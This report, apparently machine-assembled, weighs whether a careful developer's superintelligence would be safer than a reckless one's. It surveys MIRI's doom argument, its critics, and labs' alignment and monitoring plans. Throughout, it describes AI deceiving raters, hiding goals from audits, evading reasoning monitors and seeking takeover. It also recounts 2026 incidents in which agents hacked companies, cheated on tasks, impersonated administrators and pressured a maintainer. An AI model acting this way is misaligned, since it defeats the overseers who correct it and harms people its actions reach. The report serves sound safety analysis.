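# Would superintelligence from a careful developer be safer than a reckless one's?

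## What is being compared, and the main answers

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and research. Some AI companies openly plan to build it. They differ in how much they spend on safety, how they test their systems and what they will give up when a test goes badly. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether those differences would matter much if a company succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the differences would hardly matter, because a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it. The heads of leading AI companies and many researchers answer that the builder's care greatly changes the risk, and some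 scientists see no risk of extinction.

### The terms and the two questions

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check or stop it. That last condition is the hard one, since a developer can usually correct a weak system after it misbehaves. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the institute's position, divides the work into outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that a very capable system could safely pursue, and inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI's researchers consider inner alignment the more fundamental problem. They fear that failure could lead to a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals gain control that humans cannot win back. They argue that this could happen without malice, because a system with almost any goal has a use for power and resources,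 a reason to avoid shutdown, and a reason to treat humans who might interfere as obstacles.

In this report, a careful developer spends heavily on alignment and security, tests before each step, and will give up time or revenue when tests go badly. A reckless developer does only the safety work that its products or the law require. Both labels describe conduct, so good intentions alone do not make a developer careful. A well-behaved product does not either, because every company has a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from insulting customers or deleting their files. Real companies fall somewhere between the two.

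People often conflate two questions in this comparison. The first is how likely a catastrophe is if a given developer builds superintelligence, and the second is whether that developer's presence in the field raises or lowers the total risk. A developer can be safer than its rival without lowering the total risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reckless developer has the field to itself and its superintelligence would have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful rival enters, with a risk of 40% and an even chance of getting there first. If the first superintelligence settles the outcome and nothing else changes, the total risk falls to 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%. But competition may make the reckless developer hurry. If that raises its risk to 80%, the total is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%, the same as before the careful developer entered, even though the careful developer's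 system is half as dangerous as its rival's. If the reckless developer instead reduces its own risk by copying the newcomer's safety methods, the total drops below 50%.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think care would fail

This arithmetic hardly matters to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they put every builder's risk close to certainty. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that no team using anything like modern methods can build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They add that if it were remotely possible, today's companies would still fail, because even the more cautious ones are reckless.

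The technical half starts from how developers make these systems. Engineers run a simple optimisation procedure over trillions of words, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced but produced creatures that crave ice cream. Such cravings once led people to nutritious food, but stopped doing so reliably when their surroundings changed. They expect a trained AI to acquire similar stand-ins for what its developers wanted, which would look fine in training but produce strange behaviour once the system was far more capable.

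If that is right, much of what a careful developer does fails to address the problem. It can test more, but tests measure behaviour, and a system can behave well for reasons other than having the intended goals. It can reject candidate models that show dangerous patterns of thought, but MIRI's researchers warn that this may only make such thoughts harder to detect. They also think many of the problems will not appear until the first critical try, the first time an AI is in a position to take over.

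The thesis applies only if the builder uses "anything remotely like current techniques", a condition that the book's title omits. Kraus (2025) quotes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security publication Lawfare. MIRI's researchers expect that AI could in principle be built without these defects, but they call this a long-term hope rather than a prospect for the systems now in view. Their claim is therefore about the current state of knowledge, and it does not depend on competition between developers. In a September 2025 blog post, MIRI (2025) imagined a single project under tight international controls, with all other frontier development banned, which is about as careful a developer as anyone has proposed. It still judged that by far the most likely outcome was that everyone dies.

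The half of the thesis about today's companies rests on their conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares single out Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which many observers regard as a leader on safety. They write that it changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it cannot meet them, that its plans are vague, and that observers rate it well only relative to its competitors. They also deny that reckless companies will fall behind through incompetence. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing managers played down a known flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes that killed 346 people, yet both firms remained among the largest in their industries. Even if all these criticisms are fair, the technical half of the thesis could still be false. The criticisms would then show that companies need to do better, which nearly contradicts the claim that doing better is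 useless.

### How MIRI came to this view

The institute first set out to build a safe AI itself, a plan it now tells everyone else to drop. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and until 2006 its official purpose was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture he thought a benevolent AI would need. Notes from Open Philanthropy (2011), a grantmaker, record that he still had a team in mind a decade later and planned to attend a conference on artificial general intelligence to make the connections for building it "down the line".

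In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote, in a post ostensibly meant as an April Fool's joke, that humanity would not solve alignment and that survival was unattainable. MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and explained the change in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The update said alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it put policy and public communication ahead of research. A footnote added that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, said the new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would be enough.

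One can read this history as testimony from people who tried for two decades to be the careful developer and concluded that nobody could be, or as the record of a habitually overconfident group. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalled Yudkowsky's old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but fairly pointed out that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. The institute's past also bears on total risk. Transformer's *Book Review* noted that Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first major backer, and so helped start the race he had warned against.

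*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), written for the book's first anniversary, argues that the past year brought the world closer to the outcome in the book's title. It says that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation-state in its Mythos model. In May, by its account, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and by July they were hacking other companies. The agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The post says OpenAI admitted none of this until the end of July, and that in August the situation proved worse than the first announcements implied. Soares, who posts as So8res, has since told Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, that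 humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

The year's events are decent evidence for the charge of recklessness, and this evidence also applies to Anthropic, since the post lists a similar incident in which one of its models manipulated people. The events are weaker evidence that no developer can succeed, because these agents were far from superintelligent, and people were able to stop them and find out afterwards what had happened.

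### Three other answers

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reached a conditional version of MIRI's conclusion. She argued that takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead without pausing, training on human feedback scales up to systems that can do science on their own, and companies take only the most basic precautions against takeover. She imagines a firm, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, by rewarding whatever human raters approve of. Raters make mistakes, so some deceptions earn more reward than honesty does. A model that understands its own training will learn to look safe at all times and to deceive when that earns more reward. After Magma releases many copies to speed up research, humans lose track of what the copies are doing, and seizing control becomes a better strategy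 than pleasing the raters. If people catch an early attempt and penalise it, Alex will probably learn to wait for a better opportunity. Cotra did not believe that companies would necessarily be so naive. She made the assumption to see what happens without special effort, and left open how much that effort would help. Magma takes safety seriously in the everyday sense, which makes the story uncomfortable for companies that think of themselves as responsible. In 2026 Cotra took part in an investigation of OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reported that the agents had developed a "universal cheat". That fits the step in her argument about reward, but does not show the later step, an attempt to seize power.

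Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the chance of disaster is not fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and by the societies that govern it. He thinks that whether humans lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. In his view, the right choices make the risks very small, though never zero, and carefully built systems can help defend against careless ones. He also thinks a careful company can lead its rivals to be more careful, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Yudkowsky and Soares cite his estimate of a 10–25% chance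 of a civilisation-level catastrophe and ask how anyone who believes it can go ahead. His estimate is compatible with his optimism if he thinks people may well choose badly. But he only asserts that good choices would be enough, and his company depends on that being true.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now runs the company AMI Labs, treats safety as ordinary engineering. In an interview, he called the year's incidents "totally preventable" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" enclosures meant to contain the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on October 12, he said that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets, and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). Michael I. Jordan,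 a pioneer of machine learning, said that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that many of the alarmed young people at AI companies have never done real engineering (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). On this view, care matters a good deal, as it does in aviation, but it prevents accidents rather than extinction, which was never likely. LeCun also says that the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do. Better containment might well have kept them in, but his account does not explain why they were cheating on their tasks.

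### What the reviewers dispute

Reviews of the book were mixed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommended it and conceded, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that its authors had seen further ahead than he had. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* criticized its "third-rate sci-fi" and said its proposal for enforcing a ban could itself start a nuclear war. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that the authors never fully explain some of their premises. Complaints about the writing or the remedy don't settle whether the thesis is true. Kraus's review is more useful here because he names three questions that the authors leave unsettled, and a developer's care could make a difference to each.

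Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is hard by comparing it to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where defects can appear too late to fix, escalate too fast to stop or be exploited by an intelligent attacker. Kraus replies that analogies prove little about a technology without precedent. He finds the comparison with evolution especially loose, since no engineer supervised natural selection, pausing it to try clever test cases and make changes. He also thinks that near-future AI systems might contribute useful alignment research while being safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans cannot tell a right solution from a wrong one. If they are right about the second point, a careful developer's extra effort would add little safety, because the developer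 would not know when it had succeeded.

Critics also question whether a misaligned system would win. The book tells a story in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus notes that many of the steps depend on somebody's negligence. Researchers ignore signs that Sable has begun thinking in a language they cannot read, and better security at the company or at biological laboratories might have blocked it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* goes further and objects to the book's definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world, which the reviewer thinks assumes the conclusion. The reviewer adds that markets and societies resist prediction however clever the predictor, which is a reasonable doubt about how much power intelligence brings. The review also claims that language models cannot act in the world,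 but that claim has been out of date since the break-ins of 2026.

In the Sable story, the developer does no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful regulation, which Kraus found implausible. He expected that visible trouble before superintelligence would alarm the public and prompt governments to respond. That trouble has come, and Amodei mentions a White House accord and an incident hotline between the United States and China among the responses. OpenAI's slow disclosure supports the authors' doubt that humanity reacts well to shocks. Kraus's remaining objection is to the sharp line they draw between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough that a failure is final. He sees no clear reason to expect such a break, and without one a developer could keep improving alignment step by step.

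## Can testing on weaker systems make a superintelligence safe?

Engineers make most things safe by building a version, seeing how it fails and fixing it. Kraus imagines a developer improving alignment in the same way. People who think care is futile accept that this works on weak AI systems but argue that it cannot work on a superintelligence.

1. Developers can safely run tests only on systems that are too weak to take over, or that have no opportunity to.
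2. The case that matters is a system that could take over if it tried.
3. The two cases differ in ways that nobody can fully list beforehand.
4. One failure in the case that matters is final.

If all four steps hold, a careful developer collects more evidence than a reckless one, but that evidence is about weaker systems. The careful developer would not see how a superintelligence behaves until the first critical try.

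In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky said that people could overcome every alignment difficulty he listed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compared alignment to the early decades of neural networks, when most researchers used a complicated and fragile function called the sigmoid, before they discovered that a far simpler one worked much better. He expects developers to face the first critical try with similarly complicated and fragile alignment methods.

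Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, offers another comparison in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A ruler gives a general one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but one day it is large enough for a coup to succeed, and the general's conduct before that day is a poor guide to his conduct after it. Reading his mind would not be enough to rule out a coup either. If the ruler catches him wondering whether a coup would work yet and somehow removes the thought, that fix still has to work once the army is large enough.

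### The sharp left turn

The argument also requires a large difference between the two cases, since people routinely trust one another despite small differences. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares gave the main reason to expect a large one. He thinks that at some point an AI's capabilities will begin to generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its alignment will not. He calls this the sharp left turn.

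Almost any hard task rewards accurate beliefs and good planning, so many kinds of training push a system towards these same skills. Soares sees nothing comparable pushing its goals towards the ones its developers want, because good planning serves any goal. A system that plans well will also notice that being switched off would interfere with whatever it is pursuing, and this reasoning will work against its trained habit of accepting shutdown. Soares again cites evolution as a precedent, since humans came to understand that sex spreads their genes and still invented condoms.

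Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its AIs in video games and simulated worlds. They learn to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system suddenly becomes much more capable, and it keeps its skills but no longer accepts being shut down. OpenMind's tests had been accurate about the systems it tested. The story does not depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. Soares points out that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

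Soares says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it. He also admits that he expects little new evidence before the turn, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could watching systems pass certain levels of capability without a turn, but he can't say in advance which levels. This makes the hypothesis very hard to test, which is a reason to hold it less firmly than he does. He doesn't demand perfection, and would call an AI "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

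*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, compares his case with the opposite one, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy and supervision each side assumes the AI has. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic, but a developer can at least choose to provide supervision.

### How far training carries over today

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a September 2025 reply to the book, cites experiments in which researchers trained models to follow instructions in one domain, such as answering questions in English. The models also followed programming instructions and instructions in other languages. The author argues that a model already has the concept of following instructions from its earlier training on text, so a little more training is enough to make the model apply it. Bensinger makes the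 opposite point, writing that researchers painstakingly keep a model within bounds, but it breaks them as soon as a user switches to Portuguese.

Both observations can be true, since a model's willingness to follow instructions may generalize further than its refusal to follow bad ones. The first result counts somewhat against Soares, because following instructions is a large part of alignment and here it generalized well beyond the training. But neither observation involves a model that had a chance to take over. A developer can learn little from transfer from English to Portuguese about whether training will carry over from weak models to powerful ones.

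*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* rechecks Yudkowsky's 2022 list against later events. In the discussion under it, one participant argues that nobody knows how to make a model reliably care about the real result instead of its appearance, and cites current models' habit of chasing apparent success. Another replies that earlier models more often made a program "pass" its tests by deleting them, which suggests that developers can at least push a model in the right direction. This evidence concerns tasks that people can check, so it bears on whether developers can instil the goals they intend at all, and only indirectly on whether those goals would survive a gain in power.

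The first participant also says that Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment rely substantially on its models lacking the skills to hide it, and that models are beginning to acquire those skills. If so, the first step of the argument overstates what developers can learn from testing. Even on a system that could not take over, a clean test result would be weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be.

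### What smaller failures can teach

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that they can learn about alignment beforehand, and complains that Yudkowsky often moves from the first claim to the claim that they can't learn anything. Researchers can build toy versions of alignment failures and measure how well they understand a model's internal workings. They can also study deception directly by testing whether models fake good behaviour for their overseers while still too weak to benefit from it.

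Christiano also doubts that an alignment method will have to generalise straight from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training a system as it becomes smarter. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than evolution. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme, it might not fail until humans were far more capable than they are now.

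In most fields, failure forces engineers to solve a problem before they can sell anything. Christiano concedes that alignment is different. He expects companies to build valuable AI products without solving it, so they won't be forced to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less. If he is right, a developer's care matters more in AI than in ordinary engineering, because developers will do the alignment work only if they choose to.

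The philosopher William MacAskill made a related complaint in his review of the book. He thinks it skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when each generation of AI could help to align the next. Bensinger replies that progress is gradual in the book's own disaster story, and that slower progress would help only as much as giving alchemists ten years instead of one to make gold. He adds that MIRI considers present work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked in return how anyone could be so confident that all the work done before superintelligence, including work by AI, would be insufficient. The comparison with alchemy doesn't justify that confidence, because alchemists failed for lack of any chemical process that turns lead into gold, whereas MIRI thinks alignment is possible in principle.

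*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that developers can work in small steps. They have to handle the change from about GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then the next one, and so on, so the methods that aligned OpenAI's GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against Collier's review, accepts that people might learn something useful from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed. But an AI that succeeded would leave them no chance to try again, however small the step that produced it.

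Increasing capability in small steps is least reassuring when an AI hides its goals. Suppose models can conceal misaligned goals from every available test once they reach capability level X, and can take over at a much higher level Y. Developers can then study concealment only in models below X, which are bad at it, and what they learn has to hold all the way up to Y. Just below X, developers would struggle to tell whether a method had removed the hidden goals or taught the model to hide them better.

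Optimists expect warning signs because a tendency to act covertly that grows from one generation of models to the next should cause smaller harms long before a catastrophe. The exception is if an early model holds back so that a successor can take over on its behalf. That seems unlikely if each generation has different goals, but it makes sense if they share the same ones. A developer that found covert behaviour and only trained the model until the behaviour was no longer visible would have learned very little.

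MacAskill also questioned whether every failure would be final. He suggested that a misaligned AI might still be safe to have around if it disliked risk and kept its promises. Bensinger answers that seizing control is sometimes less risky for the AI than not doing so, for instance when humans might otherwise build a bolder AI that endangers the first. He also expects an AI to drop its promises once it no longer needs human cooperation. MacAskill's idea would help if developers could give an AI a lasting dislike of risk or respect for promises, but to do that they would already have to control how its motives generalise.

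### Working on a case that nobody can test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, accepts that nobody can safely test the decisive case. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental difficulty in giving an AI safe motives. It is made worse because overseers may misjudge what they see, training may fail to produce the behaviour they want, and some important situations can't be tested. The AI may also be working against its overseers, who can't read its thinking. Safe tests become scarcer as systems grow stronger, since a superintelligence good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

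Carlsmith still thinks people can make progress, partly because they often have good reason to trust without a direct test. He is confident, for example, that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. He also cites the moon landing, which engineers got right on the first try that mattered. An AI needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. The moon landing is less reassuring than it sounds, because the engineers understood the physics and earlier missions had rehearsed most of the flight.

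His better reason is that the problem can be split into steps. The developer first gets the AI to follow instructions wherever testing is safe. The developer then makes sure that the AI is not faking good behaviour, and works out whether that behaviour will continue in dangerous situations. Finally, the developer writes instructions that rule out a takeover. If the AI is not faking, it is not trying to hide the other ways it might go wrong, so researchers can look for them by studying similar changes of situation where the stakes are low.

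Much of a careful developer's effort would go into experiments. It can test an AI in a huge number of situations at computer speed, change one detail at a time, and see how each change in training alters the AI's behaviour. Psychologists cannot do this with people. Carlsmith hopes that such work, along with tools for reading models' internals, could become a rigorous science of AI behaviour. He says every part of this approach except writing the instructions poses deep challenges, and he does not call it a solution. He hopes AI will do much of the scientific work.

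### What the companies plan to do

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a careful way to develop a model. The company trains the model and audits it with many largely independent methods, such as examining its internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit turns up a warning sign, researchers look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. Once the warnings stop, the company releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

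The plan rests on the hypothesis that the loop will probably produce a model with no warning signs after reasonably few rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The second part is more fragile, because each round favours any model that passes the audits, whether it is aligned or merely good at evading them. According to the essay, a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed methods could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without making them unreliable. With only two or three methods and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. Extra spending on safety clearly helps here, since a clean result from six independent audits is much stronger evidence than a clean result from two.

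In the essay's modest example of the loop, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed this by adjusting the training. The author also reported essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught, though that was before the incidents of 2026. The plan is meant for early artificial general intelligence (AGI), at about the level of human experts. Beyond that level, the author expects both parts of the hypothesis to start failing. Existing methods will probably struggle to align systems that reason far better than people, and such systems may find ways around the audits that no human tester would think of. On whether these audits would be enough for a superintelligence, Anthropic's plan is closer to MIRI's view than the company's general optimism suggests.

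In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump far ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption lets them test their methods as models improve, and prepare for the next few increases in scale instead of for arbitrarily capable systems. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they think they would very likely have missed some major problem.

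"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, assumes that AI capabilities won't jump sharply relative to the computing power and research effort put in, but progress could still be fast in calendar time. The paper considers it plausible that AI will speed up its own development, which would leave very little time to notice a problem and react. Its defences are to train an aligned model and, in case that fails, to monitor and restrict the model as if it were an untrusted insider. It cautions against training on the monitor's verdicts, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The plan covers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

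Bensinger doubts that anyone should rely so heavily on continuity. A smooth rise in ability can still produce an abrupt rise in practical power, as with the general's army. Even Christiano, who did much to popularise the idea of gradual progress, gave abrupt progress a 30% chance in 2018. Bensinger reports that Christiano said in 2022 he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and that he later lost the bet.

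OpenAI releases successively stronger models and learns from how people use and misuse them, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In a 2023 statement that Bensinger quotes, the company acknowledged that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence, that its alignment techniques would not scale to one, and that it needed new breakthroughs. Anthropic hopes to get such breakthroughs from the AI systems that its bumpers are meant to make trustworthy.

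### Having AI do the alignment research

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes starting with an AI that reliably follows instructions on machine-learning projects that take human experts 12 months. Developers would ask it to build a successor that they could trust with 24-month projects, and that successor would build the next. The plan doesn't require an AI that anyone would trust with absolute power, and no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

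A weaker AI has ways to supervise a stronger one. Many copies could together grade a single successor. Or the weaker AI could collect hard forecasting questions from historical data and withhold the answers, so that it could grade answers it couldn't have produced itself. The author also imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers running at ten times human speed, and thinks they would do far more research in months than the whole field has done so far.

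Yudkowsky and Soares would not trust an AI able to solve alignment, and they add in their book that it would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses. Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a conversation with someone at MIRI, expects slightly superhuman AIs to fail in one of four ways. They may admit they are stumped, refuse to help or sabotage the work because helping is against their interests, confidently lead their developers astray, or visibly make no progress.

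The September post answers that the plan needs AIs that can competently do year-long research projects, not a supergenius, and asks why an AI trained to follow instructions on such projects would stop doing so on similar ones. It concedes that the AI might or might not be scheming. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, whose title uses the book's initials, adds that people can trust an AI with some things and not others, as they do with humans. Its author suspects that the book relies on an argument from an earlier MIRI paper, *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, that any AI capable and goal-directed enough for the work is also capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. That argument gives developers a strong reason to align the AI researcher first, but does not show that they can't.

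Checking the results is the harder part. Christiano argues that in virtually every field it is much easier to verify a solution than to find one, but commenters on the September post were less hopeful. One noted that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks, where software can catch it, and asked who would catch it in alignment research. Another recalled an early experiment with human feedback, in which a simulated hand only appeared to hold a ball because the human graders couldn't see the difference. An AI might similarly learn to produce arguments for its alignment plans that look sound to human graders but aren't.

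Christiano's rule probably holds for much of the work. People can confirm a flaw that an AI finds in a proposal, and can test whether a new tool for reading a model's internals makes correct predictions. The rule helps less with the claim that a system will stay obedient when it could take over, because nobody can safely check that claim, whoever makes it.

AI systems that can do alignment research can also help build stronger models. Christiano expects that AI able to double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research as well, but a company has to assign it to that work. If nearly all of the AI labour goes into capabilities, alignment research has to keep up with the little that remains. A careful developer can divide the labour differently, or delay the next model until alignment research catches up. That would leave more time to find errors in the AI's solutions,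 though it would not prove them right.

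## How much does care lower the risk?

If extra testing and restraint make AI systems safer, the more careful companies should already have better-behaved models. Any such difference was hard to see in 2026, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all entered real outside systems during tests.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious case was OpenAI's. In July, hundreds of its agents hacked Hugging Face in the break-in that Cotra helped investigate. OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together, sometimes posing as one of the site's administrators. Moody (2026) reported in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seemed to have known about the wiki for many months before disclosing it.

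Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July 30 and September 9. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The company had trouble settling on this account. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of the company's missteps, which includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

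In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a July test and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes it isn't being tested.

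Counting incidents isn't a reliable way to rank the companies, because the count depends on what each company looks for and what it publishes. A count made in July would have left out the wiki. Test conditions also differ. The British institute ran its test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, which is not how customers use Claude. A company that runs ten times as many agents gives them ten times as many chances to misbehave. A fair comparison would put every company's models through the same tests, with the same safeguards, and count failures per run.

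Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, acknowledges that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but attributes this partly to luck. That seems right, since whether a misconfigured test leads to a minor intrusion or a major one depends a good deal on what the model happens to find. The incidents show that a company with a reputation for care can make a basic containment error, and that its models can then behave badly. They provide little evidence of how much worse things would have been with less care.

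### Low risk from limited capabilities

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on several claims. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers. Given experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests, it considers undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger, which is close to what Soares fears.

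METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but redacted nothing.

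If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, then the low rating is not evidence that Anthropic's care is working. A reckless company with equally limited models would have the same protection, which will weaken as the models improve.

METR's reasons have shifted over time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already included limited capabilities as part of the case. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it also relied partly on weeks of use without a major incident. That kind of reassurance is harder to find after the summer.

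The limits on capability may not last long either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Outsiders cannot check much of this. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is defensible, and perhaps even careful, but the redactions leave the public unable to compare Anthropic with its rivals on this point.

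### A training mistake that hid shortcuts

There is better evidence that the details of training matter. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. This works only if training doesn't reward a model for keeping its cheating out of its written reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally created such an incentive. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

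A careful developer clearly does better with such a run. A developer that counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning would see a large improvement and move on. If it also checked what the model had done, it would find that its monitoring had become much less reliable. That check takes time and money, and a hurried company would see no reason to run it from the first count alone.

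But a company can know the rule and still break it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a series of process failures that Anthropic disclosed in August, including exposing its models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". On another occasion it trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Both companies made mistakes, but they also found and published them, which a reckless developer might not have done.

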